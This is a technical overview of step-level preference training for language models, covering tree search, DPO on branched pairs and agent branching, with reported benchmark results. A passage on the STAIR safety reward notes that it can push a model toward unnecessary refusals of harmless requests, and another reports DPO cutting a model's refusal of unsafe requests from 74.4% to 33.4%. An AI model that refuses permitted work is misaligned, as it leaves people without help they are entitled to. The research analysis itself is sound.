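A full tree soon becomes too large. With ten lines instead of four, it would end in 59,049 answers. *Monte Carlo tree search* avoids this by growing only part of the tree, mostly along the branches that have done well so far. Some developers use such trees to train process reward models. Liu and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, which combines this kind of search with a binary search for the first error in a solution.

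### Four stages of the search

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, took their inspiration from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by training on the results of its own tree search. Their search makes repeated passes through the tree, and each pass has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree. At each prefix s it takes the step a with the highest score Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).
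2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a prefix with no recorded next steps, the model writes several.
3. **Scoring.** The search continues to a complete answer and scores the states along the way.
4. **Backup.** The search updates the values and visit counts of every step on the path.

The selection formula is called PUCT. N(s) is the number of earlier passes through the prefix, N(s, a) is the number that took step a, p(a | s) is the model's probability of writing that step, adjusted for its length, and c is a constant. The first term favours steps that have worked. The second favours steps that have a high probability under the model but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to a step accumulate.

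The score of a state is R(s) = O(s) + C(s). The outcome O is 1 for a complete correct answer, −1 for a complete wrong one and 0 for anything unfinished. C is a self-evaluation: the same model reads the solution so far, and C is the probability it gives to the verdict "correct". The reward r(s, a) for a step is the change in R that it brings about. The backup then computes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′) and V(s) = Σₐ N(s, a) Q(s, a) / Σₐ N(s, a),

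where s′ is the prefix after the step and γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the rewards along a finished path add up to the final score minus R(s), so the model's opinions of the steps in between cancel out. Self-evaluation then affects the ranking of siblings mainly through its verdict on finished answers, and through steps that the search has never followed to the end.

### A small tree by hand

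Suppose a weaker model continues the ticket problem from the line "Four tickets cost 48 dollars." It writes the correct step A three times out of four and the mistaken step B otherwise. After A, it omits the division by four 60% of the time. After B, the only continuation is wrong. The example leaves out self-evaluation and sets c and γ to 1. When all the scores at a prefix are zero, the search takes the most likely step.

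| Pass | Score of A | Score of B | Path | Result | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A, no division | −1 | Q(A) = −1 |
| 2 | −0.63 | 0.25 | B | −1 | Q(B) = −1 |
| 3 | −0.47 | −0.82 | A, division | +1 | Q(A) = 0 |
| 4 | 0.43 | −0.78 | A, division | +1 | Q(A) = 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.71 | −0.75 | A, division | +1 | Q(A) = 0.50 |

In the second pass, for example, A scores −1 + 0.75 × 1/2 = −0.63 because its only attempt failed, while the untried B scores 0.25 × 1/1 = 0.25. In the third pass, the search returns to A and chooses again at the next line. Leaving out the division now scores −1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = −0.7 and dividing scores 0.4, so the search divides and finds the right answer.

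Five passes yield two branched pairs. At the first branch point, A is preferred to B, with a value of 0.5 against −1. After A, dividing is preferred to not dividing, with a value of 1 against −1. Both labels are right, but the label on B is based on only one visit. A's value is also much higher than the −0.2 this model would average if it continued from A by itself, because the search kept returning to the continuation that had worked.

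### Pairing and label smoothing

For each depth of the tree, Xie and colleagues choose one prefix and pair its highest-valued next step with its lowest-valued one. They choose the prefix by multiplying its visit count by the range of its children's visit counts, and they collect pairs only along paths that lead to a correct answer. Pairing extremes makes the gap in value large but also tends to pick steps whose value estimates are far off.

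One of their trees is for a chemistry question about how many oxygen molecules balance an equation. At the last step, the model gave two candidates almost the same probability, 0.38 and 0.39. After the search, their values were 0.71 and −0.45.

Since the values are noisy, the researchers soften each label according to the visit counts. Let N⁺ and N⁻ be the visits to the preferred and rejected steps, and let m be the DPO margin. The loss becomes

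L = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m), with α = N⁻ / (N⁺ + N⁻).

The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, but this loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − α, which means m = log(N⁺/N⁻). In the example, A has four visits and B has one, so α is 0.2 and the best margin is log 4, or 1.39. For the division, with three visits against one, the best margin is log 3, or 1.10.

Visit counts measure confidence imperfectly because they depend on the model's initial probabilities as well as on results. If the rejected step had more visits than the preferred one, α would exceed 0.5 and the loss would favour the rejected step. This can happen because the searches are small. For mathematics problems, the researchers made five passes per step, with five candidates for the first step and three for each later one. If one of the five candidates for the first step gets two visits, another gets none.

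### The comparison on Mistral-7B

Xie and colleagues started from the open model Mistral-7B, which they had fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems. They alternated between searching with the current model and training on the resulting pairs. For comparison, they trained one version on pairs of whole answers from the current model, using a similar amount of compute, and another on step pairs from the initial model only. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, on MATH and on ARC-C, a set of difficult school science questions.

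| Training pairs | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% |
| Step pairs, current model | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% |
| Whole-answer pairs, current model | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% |
| Step pairs, initial model | 79.9% | 31.9% | 70.8% |

The scores are dated, but the comparison is still one of the more direct tests of branched pairs, and it showed little advantage for them. Training on step pairs rather than whole-answer pairs raised scores by about one point on GSM8K and ARC-C and lowered them by 0.7 points on MATH, differences that could easily be variation between runs. The clearest exception was CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, where accuracy was 74.8% with step pairs and 63.1% with whole-answer pairs. But fine-tuning the model to answer directly, without written reasoning, reached 79.3%. The researchers suggest that the model lacked some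 of the necessary knowledge, so longer reasoning gave it more chances to make mistakes.

Using pairs from the current model helped more on ARC-C, where it added 5.6 points. However, the run with pairs from the initial model used only 19% of the commonsense training questions, while the full method used 48%, so the two runs differed in more than the source of the pairs.

A theoretical argument also supports fresh pairs. DPO can reduce the loss on a pair to zero by making the rejected answer impossible, without making the best answer any more likely. If a fixed set of samples never includes some bad answer that the current model is likely to give, no pair will train the model against it. Xie and colleagues prove that sampling from the current model avoids this problem in an idealised setting where every round of training reaches zero loss. Each round then eliminates at least one bad answer,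 until only the best remains. Real training stops short of zero loss, so an answer that loses to a better one in one round can come back and beat a worse one in the next. They suggest that this explains the repeated rises and falls they observed in accuracy.

The search took about two minutes per problem, so one pass through the 24,000 mathematics problems would have taken about 30 days on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. But accuracy usually levelled off after 30% of the data.

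### When the labels improve

Xie and colleagues also added the known worked solutions to the search trees, which raised the accuracy of the preference labels from 81.2% to 97.9%. The model's accuracy then rose further, from 32.2% to 34.7% on MATH and from 80.7% to 81.8% on GSM8K. The 2.5-point gain on MATH is larger than any difference between step pairs and whole-answer pairs on either mathematics test, so label quality can matter more than how finely the pairs divide an answer. Part of the gain may instead come from correct steps in the worked solutions that the model might never have written itself.

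Self-evaluation depended on similar help. Its prompt normally includes the correct answer as an example. The researchers measured how well the scores separated right solutions from wrong ones using AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On MATH, the AUC was 76.6 with the example answer and 48.1 without it. The model could compare a solution with the answer, but could not usefully judge solutions to these problems without it.

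Most of the gain from search came from checking the final answer. Before any preference training, the fine-tuned model solved 75.9% of GSM8K problems without search. A search guided by outcomes alone found a correct answer to 84.4%, and adding self-evaluation raised this to 85.8%.

### Training a value model on the same tree

A search tree contains a value for every step it has visited, but a preference pair records only which of two steps has the higher value. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses the values as well. Its method, SVPO, adds one small layer to the language model to predict the value of a partial solution.

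The search used a fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH. To save compute, it scores a new prefix by having the model write one more step instead of finishing the answer. If that step completes the solution, the score is 1 or −1, and otherwise it is 0. Each Q value is the running average of these scores. This may favor short solutions, because a good step accumulates zeros when it is far from the end of a solution and ones when it is near the end.

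The value layer first learns to predict the Q values. Training on sibling pairs then adds two terms to the DPO loss. One trains the value layer to rank the preferred step higher, and the other keeps the DPO margin close to the predicted difference in value.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.7% | 56.9% |
| DPO on whole answers | 78.9% | 57.1% |
| SVPO without the term linking margin to value | 80.2% | 58.3% |
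| SVPO | 81.7% | 59.5% |

Removing the last term eliminates about half of SVPO's advantage over whole-answer DPO. The remaining 1.2 to 1.3 points better reflect the effect of using step pairs, although the value layer still shares most of its weights with the language model and may influence it.

The value layer can also improve accuracy after training. When the model generated five candidates for each step and kept the one with the highest predicted value, accuracy on MATH rose from 59.5% to 64.4%. Keeping three partial solutions at a time instead of one raised it to 67.2%.

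This second use requires comparisons between *cousins*, steps at the same depth that follow different prefixes. Sibling pairs give no information about which prefix is better, so a value layer trained only on them should do badly at comparing cousins. Chen and colleagues tested this by leaving out the training on Q values. Without that training, keeping three partial solutions instead of one reduced accuracy on GaoKao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance problems, from 52.2% to 45.7%. The same change raised accuracy slightly, from 54.6% to 55.3%, when Q values were included in training.

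### Searching for safe answers

Tree search needs a score for each finished answer, and in mathematics the score can come from a simple check. Safety is harder to score because an answer should be both harmless and useful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, have the model rate its own final answers for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, each between −1 and 1. The search combines the ratings into one reward:

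R = S · H + 2S = S(H + 2).

Since H is at least −1, the factor H + 2 is positive, so every safe answer scores above every unsafe one. Greater helpfulness raises the score when S is positive and lowers it when S is negative. If someone asks for help with a crime, detailed instructions with S = −1 and H = 1 score −3, a vague reply with S = −1 and H = −0.5 scores −1.5, and a refusal with S = 1 and H = −0.5 scores 1.5. For harmless requests, where S is close to 1, a more helpful answer scores higher.

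The method first fine-tunes the model on nearly 20,000 answers in which GPT-4o reasons step by step about the request, including any risks. The model then builds a search tree of its own reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues pair siblings from the tree if the gap between their values is large enough and the better one's value is high enough, then train the model on the pairs with DPO. They repeat the search and training three times.

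StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, which were disguised here using two methods. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.41 to 0.65 after fine-tuning, then to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88 after three rounds of preference training, so a little more than half of the gain came before any preference training. The model also improved on general tests. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, rose from 25.6% to 38.7%, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.6% to 87.6%.

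A further experiment replaced the step pairs in round one with the same number of whole-answer pairs from the same trees. The StrongReject score was 0.67, compared with 0.70 for step pairs, and step pairs were also slightly ahead on the three other tests. Another experiment used all the prompts in a single round and reached 0.73, compared with 0.88 for three rounds. Generating new trees with the improved model therefore contributed much more to the gains than dividing the answers into steps.

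The reward could encourage unnecessary refusals. A flat refusal with S = 1 and H = −1 scores 1, while a perfectly helpful answer that the model rates as only slightly safe, with S = 0.3, scores 0.9. On InfoFlow, a test of handling private information appropriately, the Llama model's score fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third. Zhang and colleagues attribute another method's larger drop on this test to refusals of harmless questions about privacy.

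### Using only the outcomes of continuations

A search can also score each prefix by sampling continuations to the end and averaging their final rewards, which requires no self-evaluation or learned values. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) test this approach in *TSR*. TSR trains agents by reinforcement learning on the attempts that the search selects and does not build preference pairs, but the same scores could be used to rank siblings.

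The search is a *beam search*, which keeps a few partial attempts, tries several next actions from each and retains the best results. The table gives success rates for a 3-billion-parameter model on FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice without falling into holes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The second column compares the amount of sampling with that of ordinary training.

| How the training attempts arise | Sampling | FrozenLake | WebShop |
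|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 1× | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Independent attempts | 4× | 49.8% | 72.8% |
| Best half of complete attempts | 2× | 51.0% | 73.3% |
| Beam search, immediate rewards | 2× | 53.4% | 75.9% |
| Beam search, outcomes of continuations | Above 2× | 59.1% | 82.9% |
| Beam search, hand-written progress scores | 2× | 60.7% | 85.3% |

Outcome scores come close to the hand-written ones, which use hints such as the distance to the goal, but they require much more sampling. Djuhera and colleagues say that the continuations add compute but don't say how much. With the beam settings of their main experiments, even one continuation per candidate would require about 6 times as many actions as ordinary sampling in FrozenLake and 11 times as many in WebShop, if no attempt ended early. Their tests of ordinary sampling stop at 4 times the usual amount, so they don't compare the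 methods at equal compute. Still, quadrupling the number of independent attempts helped so little that adding more probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

The version with hand-written scores needs twice as much sampling per update but fewer updates. Compared with ordinary training, its total compute was 7% lower on FrozenLake and 41% higher on WebShop. Widening the search eventually lowered success on FrozenLake, which was 60.7% with two partial attempts open at a time, 61.3% with five and 45.1% with thirty. The wider searches selected attempts that the model was unlikely to produce, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the model could learn little from them.

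## What preference training learns from branched pairs

Rollouts, judges and search trees all produce pairs of siblings, and most methods train on those pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. We can calculate which model this loss would produce given unlimited pairs and a model flexible enough to fit them.

### The optimum at one prefix

Suppose the reference model writes both siblings, and a labeller prefers step a to step b with probability

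p = σ(A(s, a) − A(s, b)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reference model's advantages as the rewards. If m is the DPO margin of the pair, the average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

It is lowest when σ(m) = p, so the margin has to equal the difference between the two advantages. For this to hold for every pair of steps at s, the quantity β log[π(a | s) / πref(a | s)] − A(s, a) must be the same for all of them. Solving for π gives

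π(a | s) = πref(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. In the ticket problem, the two steps differ by 0.8 in advantage and the reference model writes the correct one 75% of the time. Training raises this to 87% if β = 1 and to over 99.9% if β = 0.1.

Real labels seldom follow this formula, under which the labeller would choose the mistaken step in 31% of pairs. Suppose instead that one rollout after each step decides the label, and that the trainer drops pairs in which both succeed or both fail. The mistaken step then wins only about 1% of the remaining pairs. The odds that a beats b are

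Q(s, a) [1 − Q(s, b)] / ( Q(s, b) [1 − Q(s, a)] ),

so these labels also fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the reward is log[Q / (1 − Q)] instead of the advantage. Steps with higher success rates still gain the most, but the model moves further. With β = 1, the correct step rises to 99.6%.

### One round of improvement

The advantages in the formula assume that the reference model writes the rest of the answer. The trained model is still at least as good as the reference model, because of a standard identity called the performance difference lemma:

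Vπ(x) − Vref(x) = Eπ[ Σₜ Aref(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The left side is the gain in success rate on problem x. The right side is the sum of the reference model's advantages along an answer, averaged over answers the new model writes. The average advantage at any prefix is zero under the reference model's own probabilities. The formula for the optimum shifts probability towards steps with higher advantages, so the average under the new model cannot fall below zero.

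One round of training on branched pairs does not produce the best possible model, because the pairs reflect how often the original model succeeded after each step. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time after listing cases but only 30% of the time after setting up an equation, because it often makes algebra mistakes. Training favours listing cases. If the same round also improves the model's algebra, setting up an equation might now succeed 80% of the time, but the first-round pairs still favour listing cases. New rollouts from the trained model would reverse the label, which is why many methods repeat the whole procedure.

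### GPO's theorem and its algorithm

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) connected DPO on single steps with *advantage-weighted reinforcement learning*, in which a model imitates sampled steps and gives more weight to those with higher advantages. In their experiments, ordinary DPO largely stopped improving as they added problems, while their step-level version helped as much as an eightfold increase in the number of correct solutions. But they paired a complete correct solution with a failed one cut off at the first step from which the model could not recover. The two outputs need not share any text after the problem, so these are not the sibling pairs the calculation above requires.

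Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, state the connection as Theorem 5.3. If the reference model writes the prefix and both next steps, and the advantage determines the preference, then DPO has the same optimum as

max E[ Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎) · exp(A(x, y₍<i₎; yᵢ) / β) ],

where the average is over the reference model's answers and yᵢ is the i-th step.

At one prefix, the objective is a sum of terms wₐ log π(a | s), with weights wₐ = πref(a | s) exp(A(s, a) / β). Since the probabilities π(a | s) must sum to one, the objective is highest when they are proportional to the weights, which is the DPO optimum derived earlier. The theorem is therefore correct if labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model, as its proof assumes, but not if "determines" means that the step with the higher advantage always wins.

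Yu and colleagues call this setting a "conceptual variant" of their method. The actual algorithm uses four rollouts per step to estimate the advantage of every step in an answer, and picks the step with the highest estimate, the *critical step*. It then samples a successful and a failed continuation from that step. Both answers in the pair contain the critical step, so its tokens cancel in the loss. Training on the pair therefore teaches the model what to write after the critical step but does not directly make that step more likely.

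The table compares this method with DPO on whole answers for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. BBH is a set of varied reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions in many subjects.

| Test | Before | DPO | GPO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6% | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| BBH | 60.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.8% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |

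The gain over DPO is 22 problems on MATH500 and two on AIME. Yu and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three runs, but every AIME score they report is a whole number of problems out of 30, which is unlikely for averages. The variation between runs therefore remains uncertain. Preparing the data took 1.8 times as long as for DPO.

They also tested the choice of branch point using PPO instead of DPO. Accuracy on MATH500 was 79.6% with ordinary PPO, 79.9% with restarts from random steps and about 88% with restarts from critical steps, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing where to restart. This is surprising, because the standard error of a success rate estimated from four rollouts can be as large as 0.25.

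### What hard labels change

Many of the methods described so far use *hard* preferences, in which the sibling with the higher estimated value always wins. Then p = 1, and no finite margin minimises the loss. Every update pushes the rejected step's probability closer to zero, whether the siblings differ in value by 0.8 or by 0.01. β no longer determines where training ends up, so the result depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

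Keeping only the best and worst siblings discards still more information. Suppose three steps have success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the reference model writes each a third of the time. With Bradley-Terry labels for all three pairs and β = 0.2, the optimal model writes them 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. With only a hard label between the best and worst steps, the loss approaches zero for any model that almost never writes the worst step, even if it writes the middle step far more often than the best.

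### Adding the size of the advantage

Step-APO, a loss that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduce in *CPL*, includes the difference in value between the siblings:

L = −log σ( m − [V(s⁺) − V(s⁻)] ).

Step-APO scales each update in proportion to σ(V(s⁺) − V(s⁻) − m), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the prefixes ending in the preferred and rejected steps and m is the margin. When training starts, m is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. Step-APO gives a weight of 0.67 to a pair whose gap V(s⁺) − V(s⁻) is 0.7, which is typical of the paper's data. It also keeps pushing such a pair to a larger margin than DPO does.

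Step-APO's derivation does not quite match the data. It assumes that labels depend on the immediate reward for a step, which is zero until the final answer, but the real labels depend on the values. If labels followed a Bradley-Terry model of advantages, the best margin under this loss would be twice the difference in advantage, because the values affect both the label and the formula. The actual labels are hard, however, so the loss has no finite optimum. Step-APO is better understood as giving more weight to pairs with larger gaps.

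Wang and colleagues applied it to search trees in which each step is part of a plan and the last step writes out the solution. All the preference methods in the table used data from the same search and started from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 36.3% | 63.8% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
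| DPO on whole answers | 37.7% | 69.3% | 43.9% | 24.2% |
| DPO on step pairs | 37.9% | 69.8% | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Step-APO | 40.6% | 71.1% | 48.8% | 31.3% |

Training on step pairs alone barely improved on training on whole answers, but adding the values raised accuracy on MATH by a further 2.7 points. The larger gains on HumanEval and GPQA amount to only 10 and 12 questions.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the pairs. Pairing every plan step of positive value with every sibling of negative value worked better than using only the best and worst steps, though it also produced more training data. But using every possible pair of final solutions made the results worse. A second round of search and training raised accuracy from 40.6% to 41.6% on MATH and from 71.1% to 73.8% on GSM8K. That round used 15,000 questions instead of 5,000, so the gains can't be attributed entirely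 to the better model.

### Ranking a whole list

Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, replace the pair with a ranked list of answers from a tree. Each answer yᵢ has a score vᵢ between 0 and 1, and rᵢ = β log[πθ(yᵢ | x) / πref(yᵢ | x)]. The loss adds up all the pairs in the list:

L = −Σ λᵢⱼ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), over all pairs with vᵢ > vⱼ,

λᵢⱼ = |2^vᵢ − 2^vⱼ| × |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|.

τᵢ is the answer's current position when the model's own rᵢ values rank the list. For three answers with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, already in the right order, the pair of first and last counts about nine times as much as the pair of second and last. Each term is still an ordinary DPO loss with a hard label, so the scores determine how strongly the loss pushes each pair apart but do not set a target for the margin.

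Liao and colleagues make a second change to address shared steps, which they say reduce the margin between answers. They multiply each step's contribution to the margin by 1 + c, where c is the cosine similarity between the steps at that position in the two answers. For an identical shared step, c is 1, which doubles the contribution, but they acknowledge that the contribution is zero and so doesn't change. After the branch point, the rule gives more weight to similar steps than to different ones, although its stated purpose is to emphasise the steps that distinguish the answers.

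The experiments used ten answers per problem, most of them continuations of partial correct solutions, and ChatGPT scored the answers. Averaged over four mathematics tests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 45.2% before training, 50.9% after DPO and 54.4% after TPO. Removing the list ranking lowered the score by 2.4 points, while removing the step weights lowered it by 0.4. The benefit of the list may come partly from the additional answers and scores. The same model's HumanEval score fell from 75.0% before training to 68.3% after DPO and 65.9% after TPO.

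### Rewards for every step

Full-Step-DPO, the method from Xu and colleagues, changes the update itself. It keeps DPO's overall weight for the pair but replaces the rest of the gradient with

Σᵢ αᵢ⁺ ∇ log π(sᵢ⁺) − Σᵢ αᵢ⁻ ∇ log π(sᵢ⁻),

αᵢ⁺ = exp(γrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γrⱼ), αᵢ⁻ = exp(−γrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−γrⱼ).

Here sᵢ is a step and rᵢ is its score from a process reward model. High-scoring steps get the most weight in the preferred answer, and low-scoring steps get the most in the rejected answer. The effect is mild at the paper's setting of γ = 0.5, because scores lie between 0 and 1 and one step's weight can therefore be at most 1.65 times another's in the same answer. The weights also sum to one in each answer, so long answers no longer dominate the update, which might explain part of the benefit.

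Xu and colleagues trained on whole-answer pairs, matching the four highest-scoring correct solutions out of 32 with the four lowest-scoring incorrect ones. If their loss were applied to branched pairs, the shared steps would no longer cancel. For example, two answers might share a first step that scores 0.9 and have second steps that score 0.9 and 0.1. The shared step would then have a weight of 0.50 in the preferred answer and 0.40 in the rejected one, so training would make it slightly more likely. The loss could thus teach the model something about the prefix, which ordinary DPO on branched pairs does not.

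Across four models, Full-Step-DPO scored 0.3 to 3.2 points higher than Step-DPO on MATH and 0.9 to 1.9 points higher on GSM8K. Its advantage over DPO is much larger but less informative, because DPO reduced Qwen2-7B-SFT's MATH accuracy from 53.9% to 20.0% in these experiments, whereas Lai and colleagues had obtained 55.0% with DPO on the same model.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

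DPO increases only the difference between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, so it can lower both as long as the rejected one falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement* when the average log probability of preferred outputs falls while the loss improves. Their theory predicts more displacement when the two outputs are similar, which is a serious objection to training on pairs that share a prefix.

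Displacement does harm when probability moves from the preferred step to something worse, but it can also move to something better. Among the three steps with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the middle one wins its comparison with the worst, yet its probability falls from 33% to 12% at the optimum because a better step exists.

Razin and colleagues produced both kinds by training models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell as low as 0.03 on average, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

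Training on a one-token pair may not make the preferred token more likely, because changing shared weights has side effects. A model scores each token by multiplying the token's vector W by a hidden state h, which represents the text so far. Training moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, and this changes every token's score. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. For each unit of movement, the score of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "Yes" rises by 1, so "No" gains relative to "Never" but loses relative to "Yes". Training also changes the token vectors, which raises the score of "No", so the net change in its score depends on which effect is stronger.

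For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CHES:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²,

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the positions in each output. Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement. The score cannot rank one-token siblings, because both have the same single hidden state and CHES is always zero. What matters there is the similarity of the token vectors.

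The effect can be dangerous. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, the model's refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Identical and paraphrased openings

Zhao, Min and colleagues raise a related objection in *Beyond Step Pruning* (AAAI 2026). They observe that a model's answers to the same problem often begin alike and write that "these shared prefixes can confuse the DPO loss". This cannot be right for identical text, because shared tokens cancel exactly. The length of the shared text therefore cannot by itself cause displacement in what follows.

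The cancellation also saves computation. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) processes the shared prompt once instead of twice, which made training 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast on common datasets without affecting convergence. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, the ideal speedup for a prefix of p tokens and two continuations of c tokens each is 2(p + c) / (p + 2c). With 300 shared tokens and 30-token steps, that is about 1.8.

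Zhao and colleagues give an example of a different problem. Three answers begin by proposing to expand an expression with the binomial theorem, each in different words. Because the words differ, their terms in the loss don't cancel, and the loss rewards one phrasing over another with the same meaning. This happens when whole answers are paired, and branching is a way to avoid it.

Their own method uses branched pairs. For each step of a written solution, the model writes an alternative from the same prefix. The written step is the preferred output and the model's step is the rejected one. The method then selects pairs in which the written step is improbable under the model and raises the model's success rate. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.5% on six mathematics tests with whole-answer DPO, 53.7% with all the step pairs and 55.0% with a selection containing 12% of the preferred tokens. Training on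 a random selection of the same size gave 52.0%. Because the two steps come from different sources, style remains a confound, and the procedure does not check that the rejected step is wrong.

### Repairs for displacement

The warning about similar outputs still applies to the text after the branch point. If two siblings differ only in a number, such as "= 15" and "= 30", training against the second could make some other wrong number more likely.

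One fix is to add a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred output. Razin and colleagues cite several methods that do this, including DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024). In a branched pair, the term should cover only the continuation, or the model will learn to imitate the prefix too.

Razin and colleagues had more success removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores, which prevented the fall in refusals. In branched data, this can discard useful pairs, since the most similar siblings are often the ones that best isolate a single decision. Sampling new pairs from the trained model may help without discarding them, because a wrong continuation that has become more likely will appear more often among the new siblings, and a later round can train against it.

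## Branching in multi-turn agents and conversations

A program can return a model to the middle of an answer by feeding it the text up to that point. This isn't enough for an agent that edits files or fills in web forms, because its actions change things outside the text. If it has deleted a file, cutting the transcript back to an earlier point doesn't restore the file. Conversations raise a similar difficulty, since a person who has read one reply can't forget it before responding to another.

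### Saving and restoring an environment

He et al. run their agents in sandboxes, closed environments whose state a program can save and later restore. For ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, they write the simulator's state to disk. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, they run each code repository in a container and save the agent's file changes as a separate layer. This layer doesn't include running programs, so a server the agent started before the branch point would normally be missing from the restored copy. Saving takes 0.04 seconds in WebShop, 0.14 in ALFWorld and 1.9 in SWE-bench, where an episode lasts about three minutes.

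Restoring a snapshot cannot undo effects outside the sandbox, and branching carries out every alternative, including any that place an order or delete an account. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) therefore rules out training a web agent on a live site and recommends a copy of the site, a mock back end or a dry-run mode.

In long episodes, programs often shorten or summarise the history that the model sees while it acts, then train the model on the full history. Li and colleagues point out that the training state then differs from the one in which the model chose its action. Their method, RTPO, stores the exact text the model saw and trains on that.

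### From pairs to groups

Most of the agent methods below build on GRPO or use it as their main comparison. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

which applies to every token in the attempt. If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the success scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58.

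The same idea works for K siblings that continue one prefix. The leave-one-out score, which subtracts the average reward of the other siblings, can also be written as

Âₖ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} (Rₖ − Rⱼ).

A sibling's score is therefore the average of its pairwise comparisons with the others. With one success among four siblings, the success scores +1 and each failure −1/3. A preference dataset built from this group would contain three pairs, each matching the success with one failure.

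Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of reward differences, which matters when rewards are not just 0 or 1. In a group of two, the scores are +1 and −1 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 0.82 and 0.80. WebShop, for example, gives partial credit for a product that matches some of the requested features. He and colleagues leave out the division, so a small difference in reward produces a small update.

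### Branching Policy Optimization

Their method, BPO, works as follows:

1. The model runs one complete episode.
2. At the start of each step, a program computes the entropy of the model's next token, H = −Σ p log p. This is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%.
3. The program selects the M steps with the highest entropy, keeping them at least 64 tokens apart.
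4. It restores the environment at each of these steps, and the model samples K − 1 alternatives and runs each to the end. The original episode serves as the remaining sibling.
5. The leave-one-out scores then drive a reinforcement learning update.

By the time the program has ranked the steps, the first episode is over and the environment's state has changed. An implementation must therefore save the environment's state at every step or replay the recorded actions. Saving all 25 steps of the longest SWE-bench episodes would take 48 seconds, about a quarter of the time an average episode takes. The 4% overhead that He and colleagues report counts only the steps selected for branching.

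They tested BPO on models that they had first fine-tuned on recorded episodes. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| GRPO | 62.1% | 60.5% | 24.0% |
| VinePPO | 63.5% | 61.2% | 25.1% |
| BPO | 67.8% | 66.4% | 29.8% |

He et al. summarise the gains as 3.6 to 6.1 points at matched compute. In the table, BPO leads GRPO by 5.7 to 5.9 points and VinePPO, which estimates values from rollouts, by 4.3 to 5.2. With Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, BPO leads GRPO by 4.8 points. BPO took 1,840 updates to match the success rate GRPO reached after 3,000.

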